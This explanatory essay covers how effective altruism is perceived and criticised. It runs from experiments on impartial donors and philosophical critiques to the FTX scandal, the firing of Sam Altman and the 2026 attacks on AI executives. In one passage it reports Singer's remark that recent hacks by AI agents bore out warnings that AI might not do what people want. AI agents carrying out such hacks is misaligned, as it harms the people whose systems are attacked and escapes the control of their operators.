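Participants in these experiments typically know one or two facts about a stranger, whereas friends know much more about each other. *Close relationship partners of impartial altruists do not report diminished relationship quality*, by Amormino, Kagel and colleagues, compared 59 people who had given a kidney to a stranger with 71 ordinary adults, and included each person's closest friend or relative. Participants made choices such as whether to give $145 to the person closest to them or split $150 evenly between that person and someone more distant. The researchers paid out a tenth of the amount for one randomly chosen decision. The kidney donors were much more likely to split the money.

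The donors' relationships did not seem to suffer. The people closest to them did not report significantly less affection or support than the people closest to the ordinary adults. These friends and relatives were also unusually generous to strangers, which may be why the donors' impartiality didn't bother them. But each donor chose which friend or relative took part, so anyone who had fallen out with a donor was unlikely to be included. People can also give away a kidney without comparing costs. In Good Good Good's *No more 'heart vs. head'*, researchers therefore treat the kidney study as promising early evidence and say it is not yet known whether people suffer socially for being effective altruists.

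Other evidence suggests that impartial people do not care less about their families in order to care more about strangers. *Impartial Beneficence Predicts Greater and More Uniform Concern for Others*, by Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues, reports three studies with 1,716 Americans in which people who endorsed impartiality expressed more concern for others overall and spread it more evenly. The studies relied on answers to questions about care, blame and guilt, so people who endorse impartiality may still neglect their families in practice.

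The coolness towards impartial donors is compatible with EA's high approval among people who read about it. Respondents to the Pulse survey read about a movement that compares charities, with no mention of a relative going without. That resembles the case in which Law and colleagues found that people approve of helping distant others. Respondents also said how they felt about EA, not whether they would want to marry an effective altruist.

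The simplest reason is that people can like one person less than another and still like both. In Everett and colleagues' first experiment, the woman who helped strangers scored above the midpoint of 4 on everything in the table, including 5.28 for warmth and 5.05 as a friend. She did badly only in comparison with a woman who had looked after her own family. A poll on whether people feel positive or negative about EA would record most of those ratings as approval.

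Approval did fall sharply when respondents were asked about giving away a tenth of one's income. Some of the drop could be because they expected to be judged, since the argument implied that most Americans were failing in a duty they could afford. Some could also be because of the money they would have to give. The poll can't separate the two explanations, because everyone who read the argument was also expected to give.

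Because so few people have heard of EA, these experiments describe a reputation it could acquire with most of the public more than one it already has. They are probably more informative about how colleagues, relatives and journalists react to individual members when they learn how those members choose their causes.

Most of these theories imply that people will trust longtermists less than bednet donors. The people longtermists hope to help are extremely distant and cannot be named, and the case for helping them first rests heavily on calculation. That would fit the low ratings Rethink Priorities found for the word "longtermism", though people may just dislike the word itself. People who warn about AI, if they are right, are describing a danger that extends to the listener's own children, so warning about it is not disloyal to family or friends. The warning can still sound like a reproach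 to someone who builds AI for a living.

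## What critics say is wrong with the movement's ideas

The volunteers in those experiments judged a donor's character, but philosophers and political writers who attack effective altruism mostly object to its reasoning. They say it ignores politics, its calculations about the future could justify anything, it descends from eugenics, and it has turned into a cult.

### It treats the symptoms and leaves power alone

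The philosopher Amia Srinivasan makes the political objection in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, her 2015 review of a book by MacAskill. She argues that poverty persists largely because of debt, trade rules, war, exploited labour and other arrangements that suit the powerful. Effective altruists prefer work whose results they can estimate, and the results of reorganising a society are very hard to estimate. In her view, they therefore pay for bednets and leave the arrangements that keep people poor unchanged.

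MacAskill does apply his method to politics, and Srinivasan uses one of his cases to show its limits. MacAskill helped an Oxford student decide whether to go into electoral politics. About one in thirty politically ambitious students on her course had gone on to become MPs. He combined those odds with a cautious guess at the resources an MP controls and valued running for Parliament at £8 million, more than her other options. Srinivasan doubts that the method could produce a figure for a would-be anti-capitalist revolutionary, because someone would first have to put a value and a probability on an unrecognisably different world.

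Crary found the same preference for measurable results in animal charity. In 2019 Animal Charity Evaluators, which rates charities using EA principles, gave nine organisations one of its top two ratings. At least eight worked on farmed animals, and six of those eight mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming. The evaluator said it was more confident in its estimates of short-term welfare gains than in estimates of long-term systemic change. Crary worries that improving conditions on factory farms may help factory farming last.

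The best-known reply, the philosopher Brian Berkey's *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism* (2017), argues that the objection is either compatible with EA or implausible. If critics mean that political reform would do more good than bednets, effective altruists can agree on the evidence without giving up any principle. If critics mean that people should work for reform even when it will probably achieve less, they do contradict EA, but few people would accept that view. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Berkey borrows the philosopher Jeff McMahan's point that nobody blames a battlefield doctor for treating the wounded instead of working to abolish war. Berkey adds that global reform takes so long that it would mostly help different people and leave today's poor without help.

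Srinivasan concedes much of this in advance. She says that nothing in principle stops an effective altruist from backing a revolution, and she set up a regular donation to one of MacAskill's recommended charities halfway through reading his book. EA money has also funded campaigns for new laws on issues such as pesticides and housing, which change institutions, though not on the scale she has in mind.

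Critics disagree about how serious the objection is. The philosopher Brian Leiter, commenting on Crary on the blog Leiter Reports, called it "the really decisive one". But Crary, in Oxford Public Philosophy's *Letter to a Young Philosopher*, describes it as the best known of her three criticisms and the least threatening. She thinks the deeper fault is that effective altruists try to judge from no particular point of view. She argues that people can recognise an injustice only from a position within social life, often with help from those who suffer it, so better metrics won't fix the method. Her argument depends on a theory of moral knowledge that, as she acknowledges, many of her colleagues reject. And someone who accepts it still has to divide a limited budget among many injustices, which is the problem effective altruists were trying to solve.

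Alexander Dietz has suggested instead that EA neglects what people owe collectively. Berkey (2019), in *Collective Obligations and the Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, answers that this is not a plausible reading of the critics. In an earlier article, Berkey had already replied to the idea itself, arguing that a person's reasons to do their share of a joint task depend partly on whether others will do theirs.

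A more modest version of the criticism looks stronger. In *Effective altruism and systemic change*, Broi (2019) questions two of the movement's working assumptions rather than its principles: that each extra dollar given to a cause does less than the one before, and that the easiest gains come first. Both assumptions make crowded causes look like poor value. But a political campaign can achieve almost nothing until enough people join, and then achieve a great deal. Berkey's reply doesn't answer this, because someone with good principles can still apply them with the wrong method.

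### Small chances of enormous futures

Longtermists differ from many other moral thinkers in holding that an extra person with a good life makes the world better. The alternative, which philosophers call the intuition of neutrality, is that what matters is how well people live and not how many there are. The argument that critics attack goes roughly like this:

1. An extra person with a good enough life makes the world better.
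2. If humanity survives, an enormous number of such people could live.
3. To compare projects, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability.
4. So a minute reduction in the risk of extinction is worth more than almost anything anyone could do for people alive now.

Srinivasan illustrates it with a figure from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who estimated that 10^52 people could live in the future if humanity learns to travel between the stars and to upload minds to computers. Give that estimate only a 1% chance of being right, and imagine a project that lowers the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. The project saves 10^52 × 10^−2 × 10^−20 = 10^30 lives in expectation. That is 10^21 times as many as saving a billion people today. (Srinivasan gives a much lower ratio, a hundred billion, but it makes no difference to her point.)

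Crary (2023), in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, says a goal as valuable as longtermists take theirs to be would justify almost any means, including steps that led to the deaths of millions. She grants that not all longtermists contemplate such things, but sees few safeguards in the theory. She also thinks the theory makes them callous about disasters that would leave survivors. MacAskill's best guess is that some people would live through fifteen degrees of warming, and Ord has written that thirteen degrees would be a global calamity but not an existential catastrophe. Both may be right about survival, but Crary objects that they rank a disaster that could kill billions below a less likely one that would kill everybody.

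The "any means" charge depends on the premise that only results matter, which is not on the list. Berkey argued in the Wharton interview that EA doesn't require this premise. He sees its core as the idea that people have strong reasons to help others and should be guided by evidence about how, which people with very different moral theories can accept. Someone who thinks murder is wrong whatever it achieves can accept all four steps and still refuse to kill. But EA doesn't require members to believe that, and a member who thinks only results matter would need another safeguard.

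The complaint about crowding out the living is harder to answer. A rule of ignoring very small probabilities, say one in a million or less, would reject every one of a thousand projects that each cut the risk by one in a million, even though together they would cut it by about one in a thousand. Singer responds differently. Crary quotes him in 2021 doubting that this is a uniquely important moment in history, and arguing that lifting people out of poverty is about as likely as anything to improve the long run and is good in any case. Berkey notes that revolution also offers a small chance of a large benefit, and asks on what principle critics rank it above both bednets and preventing extinction.

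The case for working on AI can be made without the enormous numbers. Suppose, again with invented figures, that AI has a 10% chance of killing the roughly eight billion people now alive. A project that lowered the chance to 9.99% would save 800,000 of them in expectation, without counting future people. A sceptic then has to make an argument about AI, either that the 10% is wrong or that the project won't work.

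The economist Bryan Caplan makes the crowding-out complaint from a pro-market position. Veit (2026), in *Bryan Caplan vs Effective Altruism*, quotes Caplan praising the movement's work on deworming and malaria, and lamenting that many members have since "basically lost interest" in cheap ways to save lives. Caplan blames groupthink and paranoia, and expects the harm from efforts to hold back AI, which he considers promising, to outweigh all the good EA has done. His claim that many members lost interest is hard to reconcile with the 2024 survey, in which members rated global health as highly as AI. His prediction of net harm follows only if the danger from AI is small, and his appeal to common sense does not establish that.

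### TESCREAL and the argument from ancestry

In 2024 the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres published a paper that groups EA with six other movements under the acronym TESCREAL. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want technology to give people longer lives and new abilities, and extropianism was an early, very optimistic branch of transhumanism. Singularitarians expect machines to overtake human intelligence and transform the world. Cosmists hope that minds will spread through the universe. Rationalists try to reason better, and their community formed largely online and overlaps closely with EA.

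On its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, presents her paper with Torres as an explanation of why companies want artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any mental task. Gebru and Torres argue that the ideals behind this goal come from Anglo-American eugenics, the attempt to "improve" humanity by controlling who has children. They hold that eugenicists' prejudices persist in the race to build AGI, and they want researchers to build systems for well-defined tasks instead. Globaia, an organisation that made a simplified guide to the paper, adds that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views described.

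The biologist Julian Huxley is one link between transhumanism and eugenics. He popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and, according to an article from the University of Fribourg, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. He was also the first head of UNESCO and a founding member of the World Wildlife Fund. If his involvement discredits transhumanism, it should discredit wildlife conservation too. Critics who condemn only transhumanism need to point to something transhumanists believe or do today.

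*Against TESCREALISM* accuses Torres of the genetic fallacy, which is rejecting a claim because of where it came from. The essay also disputes that shared members justify treating several movements as one. The same person can belong to a church and a chess club, for example, even though the two groups have different aims.

Where a belief came from can still matter to whether a person should hold it. If a man trusts a family cough remedy only because his great-grandmother swore by it, and then learns that she invented the story to sell bottles, he loses his reason for thinking the remedy works, though it still might. People would be in the same position if they feared AI only because their community handed the fear down, and nobody in the community had ever had grounds for it. People who can follow the argument for the fear and check its steps are not in that position.

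Critics can also use a history to decide where to look for inherited assumptions. Crary's example is the longtermist Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis, in which he argued that saving a life in a rich country matters substantially more to humanity's future than saving one in a poor country, because people in rich countries are more innovative and productive. Beckstead later added a note denying that such lives are intrinsically more valuable and saying that public health work should generally favour worse-off countries. The original passage would be just as troubling if eugenicists had never existed, so it is much better evidence against longtermism than Huxley's career is.

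The label may also be too broad to be informative about any one person. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether it is informative at all, since effective altruists can worry about AI without being transhumanists or extropians. Torres (2023), in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, reports that the investor Marc Andreessen, a loud opponent of slowing AI down, for a while called himself a "TESCREAList" on Twitter. Torres attributes this to the common origins of AI's boosters and doomers. Those origins might explain why both groups expect AGI to be possible and momentous, but they give no reason to favor one group's view over the other's.

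### The cult charge

A movement is a cult, in the ordinary sense, if it forbids members to question its leader or doctrine, cuts them off from outsiders, and makes them give up a great deal to leave. Followers of an end-times religion, by contrast, expect an upheaval to destroy the present order and bring in a paradise, and they usually keep believing when the upheaval doesn't come.

Torres, who makes the cult charge most insistently, offers considerable evidence of luxury spending. Effective Ventures, the parent body of the Centre for Effective Altruism, bought a grand house in Oxfordshire for $18.5 million without telling most members. According to Torres, MacAskill had a budget of up to $10 million to promote a book and celebrated its release at a restaurant charging $438 a head, while presenting himself as living modestly. Torres compares the movement's leaders to televangelists. If the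 details are right, they suggest hypocrisy and bad judgement about money, but plenty of organisations that nobody would call cults have the same faults. The secrecy about the house is more relevant to the cult charge, though members soon asked about the purchase on the movement's own forum once it became known.

Crary reports that animal advocates who disagreed with EA's ratings often kept quiet for fear of alienating funders who admired the movement. Open disagreement would carry that risk in any field where a few donors hold most of the money.

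In *EA Safety* (2026), Venkatesh Rao, a blogger who has had friends among rationalists and effective altruists for nearly 20 years, describes a subtler kind of closed-mindedness. He says they are good at expressing doubt within a model, such as by saying they are 60% confident rather than 80%, but much worse at doubting the model itself, including what it counts as valuable and who is entitled to set priorities. When people from another culture or discipline see something the model cannot represent, they tend to assume that better analysis will fix the problem. Rao doesn't think their stated aims are generally malign, and notes that the group, unlike a typical cult, has porous boundaries and no formal membership.

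Members have read some of this criticism and sometimes accepted it. *Alice Crary’s philosophical-institutional critique of EA*, written by a self-described committed effective altruist, summarises one of Crary's talks for other members and calls it perhaps the most compelling broad critique from outside. MacAskill used to argue that the harm done by a banker who gives to charity was irrelevant, because somebody else would have taken the job. He and his colleagues backed away from this argument after concluding that a person who takes such a job may well increase the number of bankers.

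All this makes the literal charge implausible, but it is a weaker answer to Rao. MacAskill replaced one estimate of consequences with a better one, and Rao says the movement handles that sort of doubt well. Members who don't expect AI to kill everyone are a better counterexample. Olvera thinks there are many of them, but adds that much of the movement has not been speaking up.

Critics have long compared ideas about AI to religion. An essay published by the Social Science Research Council finds an end-times story in the work of the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who imagined technology freeing the mind from the body. In AI stories of this kind, upheaval is a necessary step towards a new Eden. The essay likens fear of superintelligent AI to the coming of Gog and Magog, the enemies whose attack precedes redemption in Jewish tradition. The comparison fits people who expect AI to deliver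 paradise better than it fits those trying to prevent the upheaval, who don't consider it necessary. A story with this shape can also be true, as when a doctor correctly predicts that a patient will get much worse and then recover.

### Opposite complaints from left and right

*Defective Altruism* (2022), published in the socialist magazine Current Affairs, criticised the movement as too comfortable with power. It argued that socialism is the most effective altruism and that EA offers nothing to movements for global justice. In 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, also used the phrase "defective altruism", in his case to mock Anthropic after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its AI without restrictions, according to *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, 2026).

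The attacks of autumn 2026 show the same contrast. In *The Nation*, Futrelle quotes David Sacks, the Trump administration's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, who sees AI safety as a step towards a "massive power grab" by bureaucrats and globalist institutions. Breitbart blames "far-left" billionaires, though Futrelle doubts that any exist. Futrelle thinks EA has far worse excesses than its warnings about AI. In *The New Republic*, *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build.

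| | Critics on the right | Critics on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains power | Regulators and global institutions | Billionaires and technology companies |
| Concern for strangers | Too much, at the expense of family and country | Too little, since the money goes to other effective altruists |
| Markets | EA would hold back a valuable industry | EA leaves capitalism unquestioned |

Some of these complaints can be true together. Effective altruists can take a billionaire's money and also campaign to regulate the billionaire's company, but they can't both care too much about strangers and only pretend to care. Critics on both sides could be right about different faults, so criticism from both sides doesn't show that the movement has found a sensible middle.

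Singer published his reply on 20 October 2026, aimed almost entirely at the right. A memo circulating in the White House had accused effective altruists of "putting shrimp over families". Singer pointed to the lives that GiveWell's charities are expected to save, and contrasted them with the administration's cuts to foreign aid, which he says have probably caused hundreds of thousands of preventable deaths. He also credited effective altruists with warning a decade ago that AI might not do what people want, which recent hacks by AI agents have borne out.

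This is a good answer to officials who accuse the movement of neglecting people, but it offers little to a socialist who hates the aid cuts as much as Singer does and thinks that charity doesn't address the causes of poverty. A month later, Jacobin complained that the money increasingly stays within the movement. Singer's totals for GiveWell don't settle this, because they leave out what other EA donors spend on EA's own institutions. In his title, Singer says that the critics don't understand the movement. That may be true of whoever wrote the shrimp memo, but Srinivasan works through MacAskill's calculations step by step before disagreeing with them.

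### Which objections bear on whether AI is dangerous

A post on a BMJ blog says that "AI doomsayers" frequently support their claims by appealing to effective altruism and longtermism. But the argument that people could lose control of advanced AI doesn't depend on either philosophy. It rests on claims about how developers train AI, what goals it might acquire and how capable it could become. Proving that EA neglects capitalism, grew out of eugenics and wastes money on country houses would not refute any of those claims.

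Some objections affect what people should do about the danger. Someone persuaded by Srinivasan could agree that AI is dangerous but prefer laws or mass protest to paying for technical research. Rejecting longtermism would make it harder to justify spending heavily to prevent a very unlikely catastrophe, but would matter much less if the catastrophe were likely. Groupthink would be a reason to give members' shared opinions less weight, because people who learned their views from one another did not reach them independently.

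Rao's criticism applies to estimates of how large the risk is. Every estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe depends on somebody's model of how AI will develop, and that model may be wrong in ways the percentage doesn't reflect. This is a reason to be equally wary of anyone who confidently puts the chance at 50% or at 1%.

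## What wrongdoing by a few does to a movement's name

Many people who will never read a philosopher's objections to effective altruism have heard that its most famous donor went to prison. Stigma by association is the loss of standing that a person or group suffers because of a link to someone discredited. The sociologist Erving Goffman described one form of it in 1963, which he called "courtesy stigma". His examples include the wife of a psychiatric patient and the daughter of an ex-convict, whom other people treat as sharing the disgrace. Goffman noticed that this gives people a reason to avoid or end relationships with discredited people.

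Unlike an ex-convict's daughter, who did not choose her father, members of a movement chose to join it, and its leaders choose whom to promote. The movement may therefore deserve some of the blame for what a member does.

### When one member is evidence about the rest

Suppose, with invented figures, that one person in 20,000 commits a fraud big enough to make world news, and that a movement has 10,000 members. Even if the members are no worse than anyone else, there is about a 39% chance that at least one of them will commit such a fraud. If membership doubled each person's risk, the chance would be about 63%. Someone who first thought these two possibilities equally likely should, after hearing of a fraud, be only about 62% confident that membership doubles the risk.

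How the fraud came about is more informative. A bank that employs a thieving clerk may just be unlucky, but if it ignored three reports about the clerk, it has poor controls. Blaming the group is reasonable if it made the act more likely, whether because its ideas seemed to permit the act, because it attracted or promoted people prone to it, or because its leaders failed to act on what they knew.

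### What effective altruists knew about Sam Bankman-Fried

MacAskill met Sam Bankman-Fried in 2013, when Bankman-Fried was a student at MIT, and persuaded him to take a well-paid job in finance and give the money away. TIME's March 2023 investigation, *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, describes what followed. In 2017 Bankman-Fried founded Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, with Tara Mac Aulay, a former head of the Centre for Effective Altruism. They planned to donate half the profits to EA causes. Two EA donors provided the initial funding, one with $6 million and the other with a loan of $110 million in cryptocurrency. Most of the early staff were effective altruists too.

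In April 2018 Mac Aulay and three other executives asked Bankman-Fried to resign. They had prepared a document accusing him of gross negligence, misreporting numbers and lying for his own gain. He refused, and all four left along with roughly half of Alameda's 30 employees. Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to MacAskill, Nick Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky, who later became co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. At least three people warned MacAskill personally in 2018 and 2019. One of them complained in an email that he had dismissed the concerns as "rumor".

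Bankman-Fried left the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2019, the year he started the exchange FTX. The movement's leaders kept working with him. In 2022 Beckstead ran the FTX Future Fund, which gave more than $160 million to EA causes in under nine months, including about $33 million to organisations connected to MacAskill. When Elon Musk asked MacAskill that year whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill replied, "Very much so!"

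FTX collapsed in November 2022 with more than $8 billion of its customers' money missing. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner, MacAskill and colleagues apologised in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* to people whose grants they could no longer support. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

The evidence about EA's ideas is mixed. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda in its last year, testified that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian and did not think utilitarianism could justify rules against lying and stealing. MacAskill said after the collapse that Bankman-Fried had not embodied the morals of effective altruism, according to Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018*. Both may be right, because EA doesn't tell members to steal for a good cause but, as Berkey's defence of it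 implies, it also doesn't require them to reject the theory Bankman-Fried held.

The people EA attracted count both for and against the movement. EA recruited Bankman-Fried, funded his start and supplied his staff. The people who objected to his conduct and quit their jobs over it also came from EA.

The most convincing charge is failure of oversight. An early Alameda employee told TIME that Bankman-Fried's standing in the movement discouraged people from speaking out, especially if they hoped to work for an EA organisation. Professional investors put nearly $2 billion into FTX without discovering the fraud, but they had not heard from half of Alameda's first staff. However, nobody who raised concerns in 2018 and 2019 says they warned of a specific crime, and prosecutors date the start of the fraud to 2019. EA's leaders had good reason to keep Bankman-Fried at a distance, but they could not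 have learned from the warnings that he was going to take customers' deposits.

Effective Ventures, the parent body of the Centre for Effective Altruism, hired a law firm to investigate. In December 2023 it announced that the firm had found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures knew of the fraud, but it did not publish the full report. The finding does not explain why leaders who had heard that Bankman-Fried was dishonest continued to promote him.

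### What the scandal cost

The first loss was the Future Fund's money. The damage to morale is harder to measure, because people who left in disgust were unlikely to fill in a survey for members. In December 2022, Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* found a small fall in members' satisfaction with the community, and about half of respondents had new concerns about its leaders, its central organisations or its norms. A commenter on the forum post *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA* put the fall at between half a point and one point out of ten, which they considered very large, and was alarmed that one member in three had substantially lost trust in the leadership.

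A year later Rethink Priorities surveyed 398 members. *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) reports average satisfaction of 6.77 out of 10, compared with 6.99 soon after the collapse. Yet members remembered being less satisfied just after the collapse than they were at the time of the new survey. Those who had also answered the earlier survey remembered their satisfaction as 6.9 on average, but had reported 7.4 at the time. They may have misremembered, or they may have been thinking of a low point some weeks later, when more of the story had come out. The researchers find it plausible that satisfaction fell further after the first survey and then partly recovered.

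| Change that members reported, December 2023 to January 2024 | Share |
|---|---|
| Less engaged with EA than a year before | 39% |
| More engaged than a year before | 29% |
| Stopped saying "EA" but still promoted its ideas or projects | 31% |
| Stopped promoting EA for a time | 15% |
| Stopped promoting EA for good | 6% |
| Stopped donating to EA projects | 3% |

These members changed how they talked about EA much more than what they did for it. Most still trusted the three large organisations the survey asked about, though they trusted the Centre for Effective Altruism considerably less than the other two. Almost half wanted the community to change more in response to FTX than it already had. But of the 304 people who gave reasons for being dissatisfied, only 13% named FTX as a very important one. More mentioned the movement's leadership or its choice of causes. FTX could have led to some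 of the complaints about leadership, since one of the researchers suggested in the comments that the scandal had made members more willing to listen to other criticisms.

Outside the movement, the damage seems to have been limited because so few Americans had heard of EA, though the few who had heard of both EA and FTX rated EA lower. Growth suffered more visibly. EA had grown steadily until 2022, but eNCA describes several difficult years after that. By November 2026 Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, was saying "We're on an up right now," citing attendance at a conference in New York the month before. Attendance is weak evidence of a recovery, and Robinson has an interest in reporting good news. Funding prospects have improved more clearly, since Anthropic staff and early backers who favour EA causes became very rich when the company went public.

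### The firing of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, a year after FTX fell, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Two of the four directors who voted him out, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. The investor Vinod Khosla, an OpenAI backer, blamed the board's "religion" of effective altruism, and many commentators described the firing as an attempt by doomers to stop AI.

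WilmerHale, the law firm OpenAI hired to review the episode, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that his conduct did not require his removal. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had also voted to fire Altman and was not known as an effective altruist. He testified in 2025 that he had written the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, based largely on material from another senior executive.

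Toner has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so the directors felt misled about safety, among other things. She and WilmerHale disagree about whether Altman deserved to be removed, but both describe a dispute about honesty, not a plan to slow AI down. The directors' EA ties may still have made them quicker to act on their distrust. Nobody has shown that they did, and since Sutskever also voted to remove Altman, the decision can be explained without them.

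The OpenAI episode still hurt EA, though less than FTX did. In Moss and colleagues' survey, taken only weeks later, 4% of members who gave reasons for dissatisfaction said OpenAI was a very important one.

### Dropping the label

Goffman observed that people end relationships that discredit them. This describes the 31% of members who stopped saying "EA", and it also describes Anthropic. Dario Amodei signed the Giving What We Can pledge in its early years and later advised Open Philanthropy. FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic in 2022. eNCA notes that Daniela Amodei is married to Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, and that Dario Amodei now distances himself from the movement. In 2025 Daniela Amodei told *Wired* that she didn't identify with the terminology and thought "effective altruism" was a bit of an outdated term.

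Dropping the label has advantages. The founders had no part in running FTX, and a company that sells software to banks and governments has good reason not to want to answer for Bankman-Fried to every customer. The label may also be inaccurate, since someone can sign a pledge at 27 and hold different views at 40. People may also infer from it beliefs that the person doesn't hold, such as longtermism.

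Anyone can look up a pledge or a marriage, so a founder who plays down the connection can seem evasive about public facts. That hurts the credibility of a company that asks people to believe what it says about the dangers of its own products. The denial hasn't protected Anthropic from its opponents either. Hegseth still mocked the company as "defective altruism", and officials circulated a memo on Dario Amodei's connections.

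If respectable people drop the name whenever it becomes awkward, they also make it more awkward for those who keep it, because the public will then hear it mostly in connection with scandals. One of the survey's researchers thought the term might well be tarnished, but saw "a real cost" in promoting ideas piecemeal instead of under one established name.

A founder could instead say which EA ideas he accepts, which he rejects and whom he knows. Opponents could quote him, but they would have nothing to expose. Robinson has chosen a similar approach for the Centre for Effective Altruism, treating the hostile attention of 2026 as a reason to explain the movement more openly.

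### Protests, threats and a firebomb

Groups that protest against AI companies face a more frightening version of the same problem. Goldman (2026) traces the history of two of them in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, campaigns to halt the most dangerous AI development and rejects breaking the law. Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, who had both been involved in PauseAI, wanted civil disobedience. Holly Elmore, who leads the separate organisation PauseAI US, says, "I kicked them out." Reichstadter and Kirchner founded Stop AI in 2024.

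In February 2025, Stop AI members chained and locked the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and sat down outside. One of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, had taught engineering at a city college for 40 years. Local News Matters' *Jury finds woman guilty in protest that blocked access to OpenAI headquarters* (2026) reports that her convictions include trespassing, interfering with a business and refusing to disperse during a riot. San Francisco District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters can endanger public safety "as a means to an end". Kaufmyn received a two-week sentence and, according to Democracy Now!, was probably the first person jailed for protesting against the development of AI.

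Her offence was disruptive but injured nobody. The threats and attacks that followed were different, and some were more clearly connected to fear of AI than others. The table draws on Goldman's article, Duffy's *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, and police records described in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026).

| Date | Incident | Link to fears about AI |
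|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Callers told police that Kirchner was threatening to murder people at OpenAI's offices, and staff sheltered in place | Strong: he had co-founded Stop AI |
| April 2026 | Someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councilman | Partial: the note left there opposed data centres |
| 10 April 2026 | A man threw an incendiary device at Sam Altman's home and threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters | Strong: the suspect carried a document about AI's risk to humanity |
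| 15 April 2026 | A man slipped into Anthropic's lobby and said that someone was going to kill an executive | Unclear: the visit ended without violence or an arrest |
| April 2026 | A rejected or would-be employee allegedly threatened to skin the children of Anthropic staff | Weak: he alleged a theft |

The firebombing is the only actual attack on an AI executive that is clearly connected to fear of extinction. The suspect, 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama, allegedly wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to lead by example, according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026). He carried the names and addresses of AI executives and investors. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) judged that fear of extinction had probably driven him.

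He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder, and his lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). Police also searched for a possible co-conspirator, a young woman who had phoned his hotel to request a late checkout (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026). The call is slight evidence of a conspiracy.

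### Whose fault was the firebomb?

In *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail* (2026), Garry Tan, who runs the well-known start-up investor Y Combinator, calls Moreno-Gama a PauseAI member and the attack the "predictable endpoint" of an ideology backed by billions. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) describes a much weaker connection. Moreno-Gama joined the group's public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. He held no role and attended no events. Moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message but found no explicit call to violence in any of the 34.

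There is therefore little reason to blame PauseAI for its selection or oversight. Anyone could join the server. Moreno-Gama wrote there in December 2025 that "it's time to actually act", but a moderator reading that can't tell whether the writer plans to start a petition or throw a petrol bomb. His contact with Stop AI was briefer. He asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when the answer was yes.

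The charge against the groups' ideas is more serious. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter critical of AI alarm, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young people even if no speaker calls for violence. That is plausible for a few people. But in a *Politico* poll that Nolan and Forlini cite, 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. If well over a hundred million adults hold some version of the belief and one is accused of firebombing an executive over it, the belief alone makes violence only very slightly more likely. Even if the warning were linked to violence, it could still be true, and the link would be a reason to choose words carefully and to tell frightened people what they can usefully do.

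Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thinks it is wrong to blame such attacks on the mere existence of groups that ask for regulation or a pause. He warns that dismissing their concerns can feed the resentment that leads to violence. PauseAI similarly argues that without peaceful movements, desperate people would act alone with nobody urging restraint. Both claims are reasonable, but Moreno-Gama was still posting on PauseAI's server in the weeks before the attack, so if he carried it out, contact with a peaceful group did not stop him.

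OpenAI's staff disagreed in public about how much to blame the critics. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment there, objected to lumping all critics together as doomers, though he viewed Lehane's remarks more favorably after reading them in full.

### How the groups responded

PauseAI, Stop AI and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against AI risks and is PauseAI's largest single funder, all condemned the attack within days. Stop AI had earlier reported one of its own founders, Kirchner, which was harder than condemning a stranger and is better evidence of a commitment to nonviolence. After he allegedly assaulted one of the group's leaders in November 2025 and talked of abandoning nonviolence, it warned security staff at the major AI companies that he might be dangerous.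 In its public statement, which appears in the forum post *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, the group also told him that he had not yet crossed a line he couldn't come back from. He was still missing the following April.

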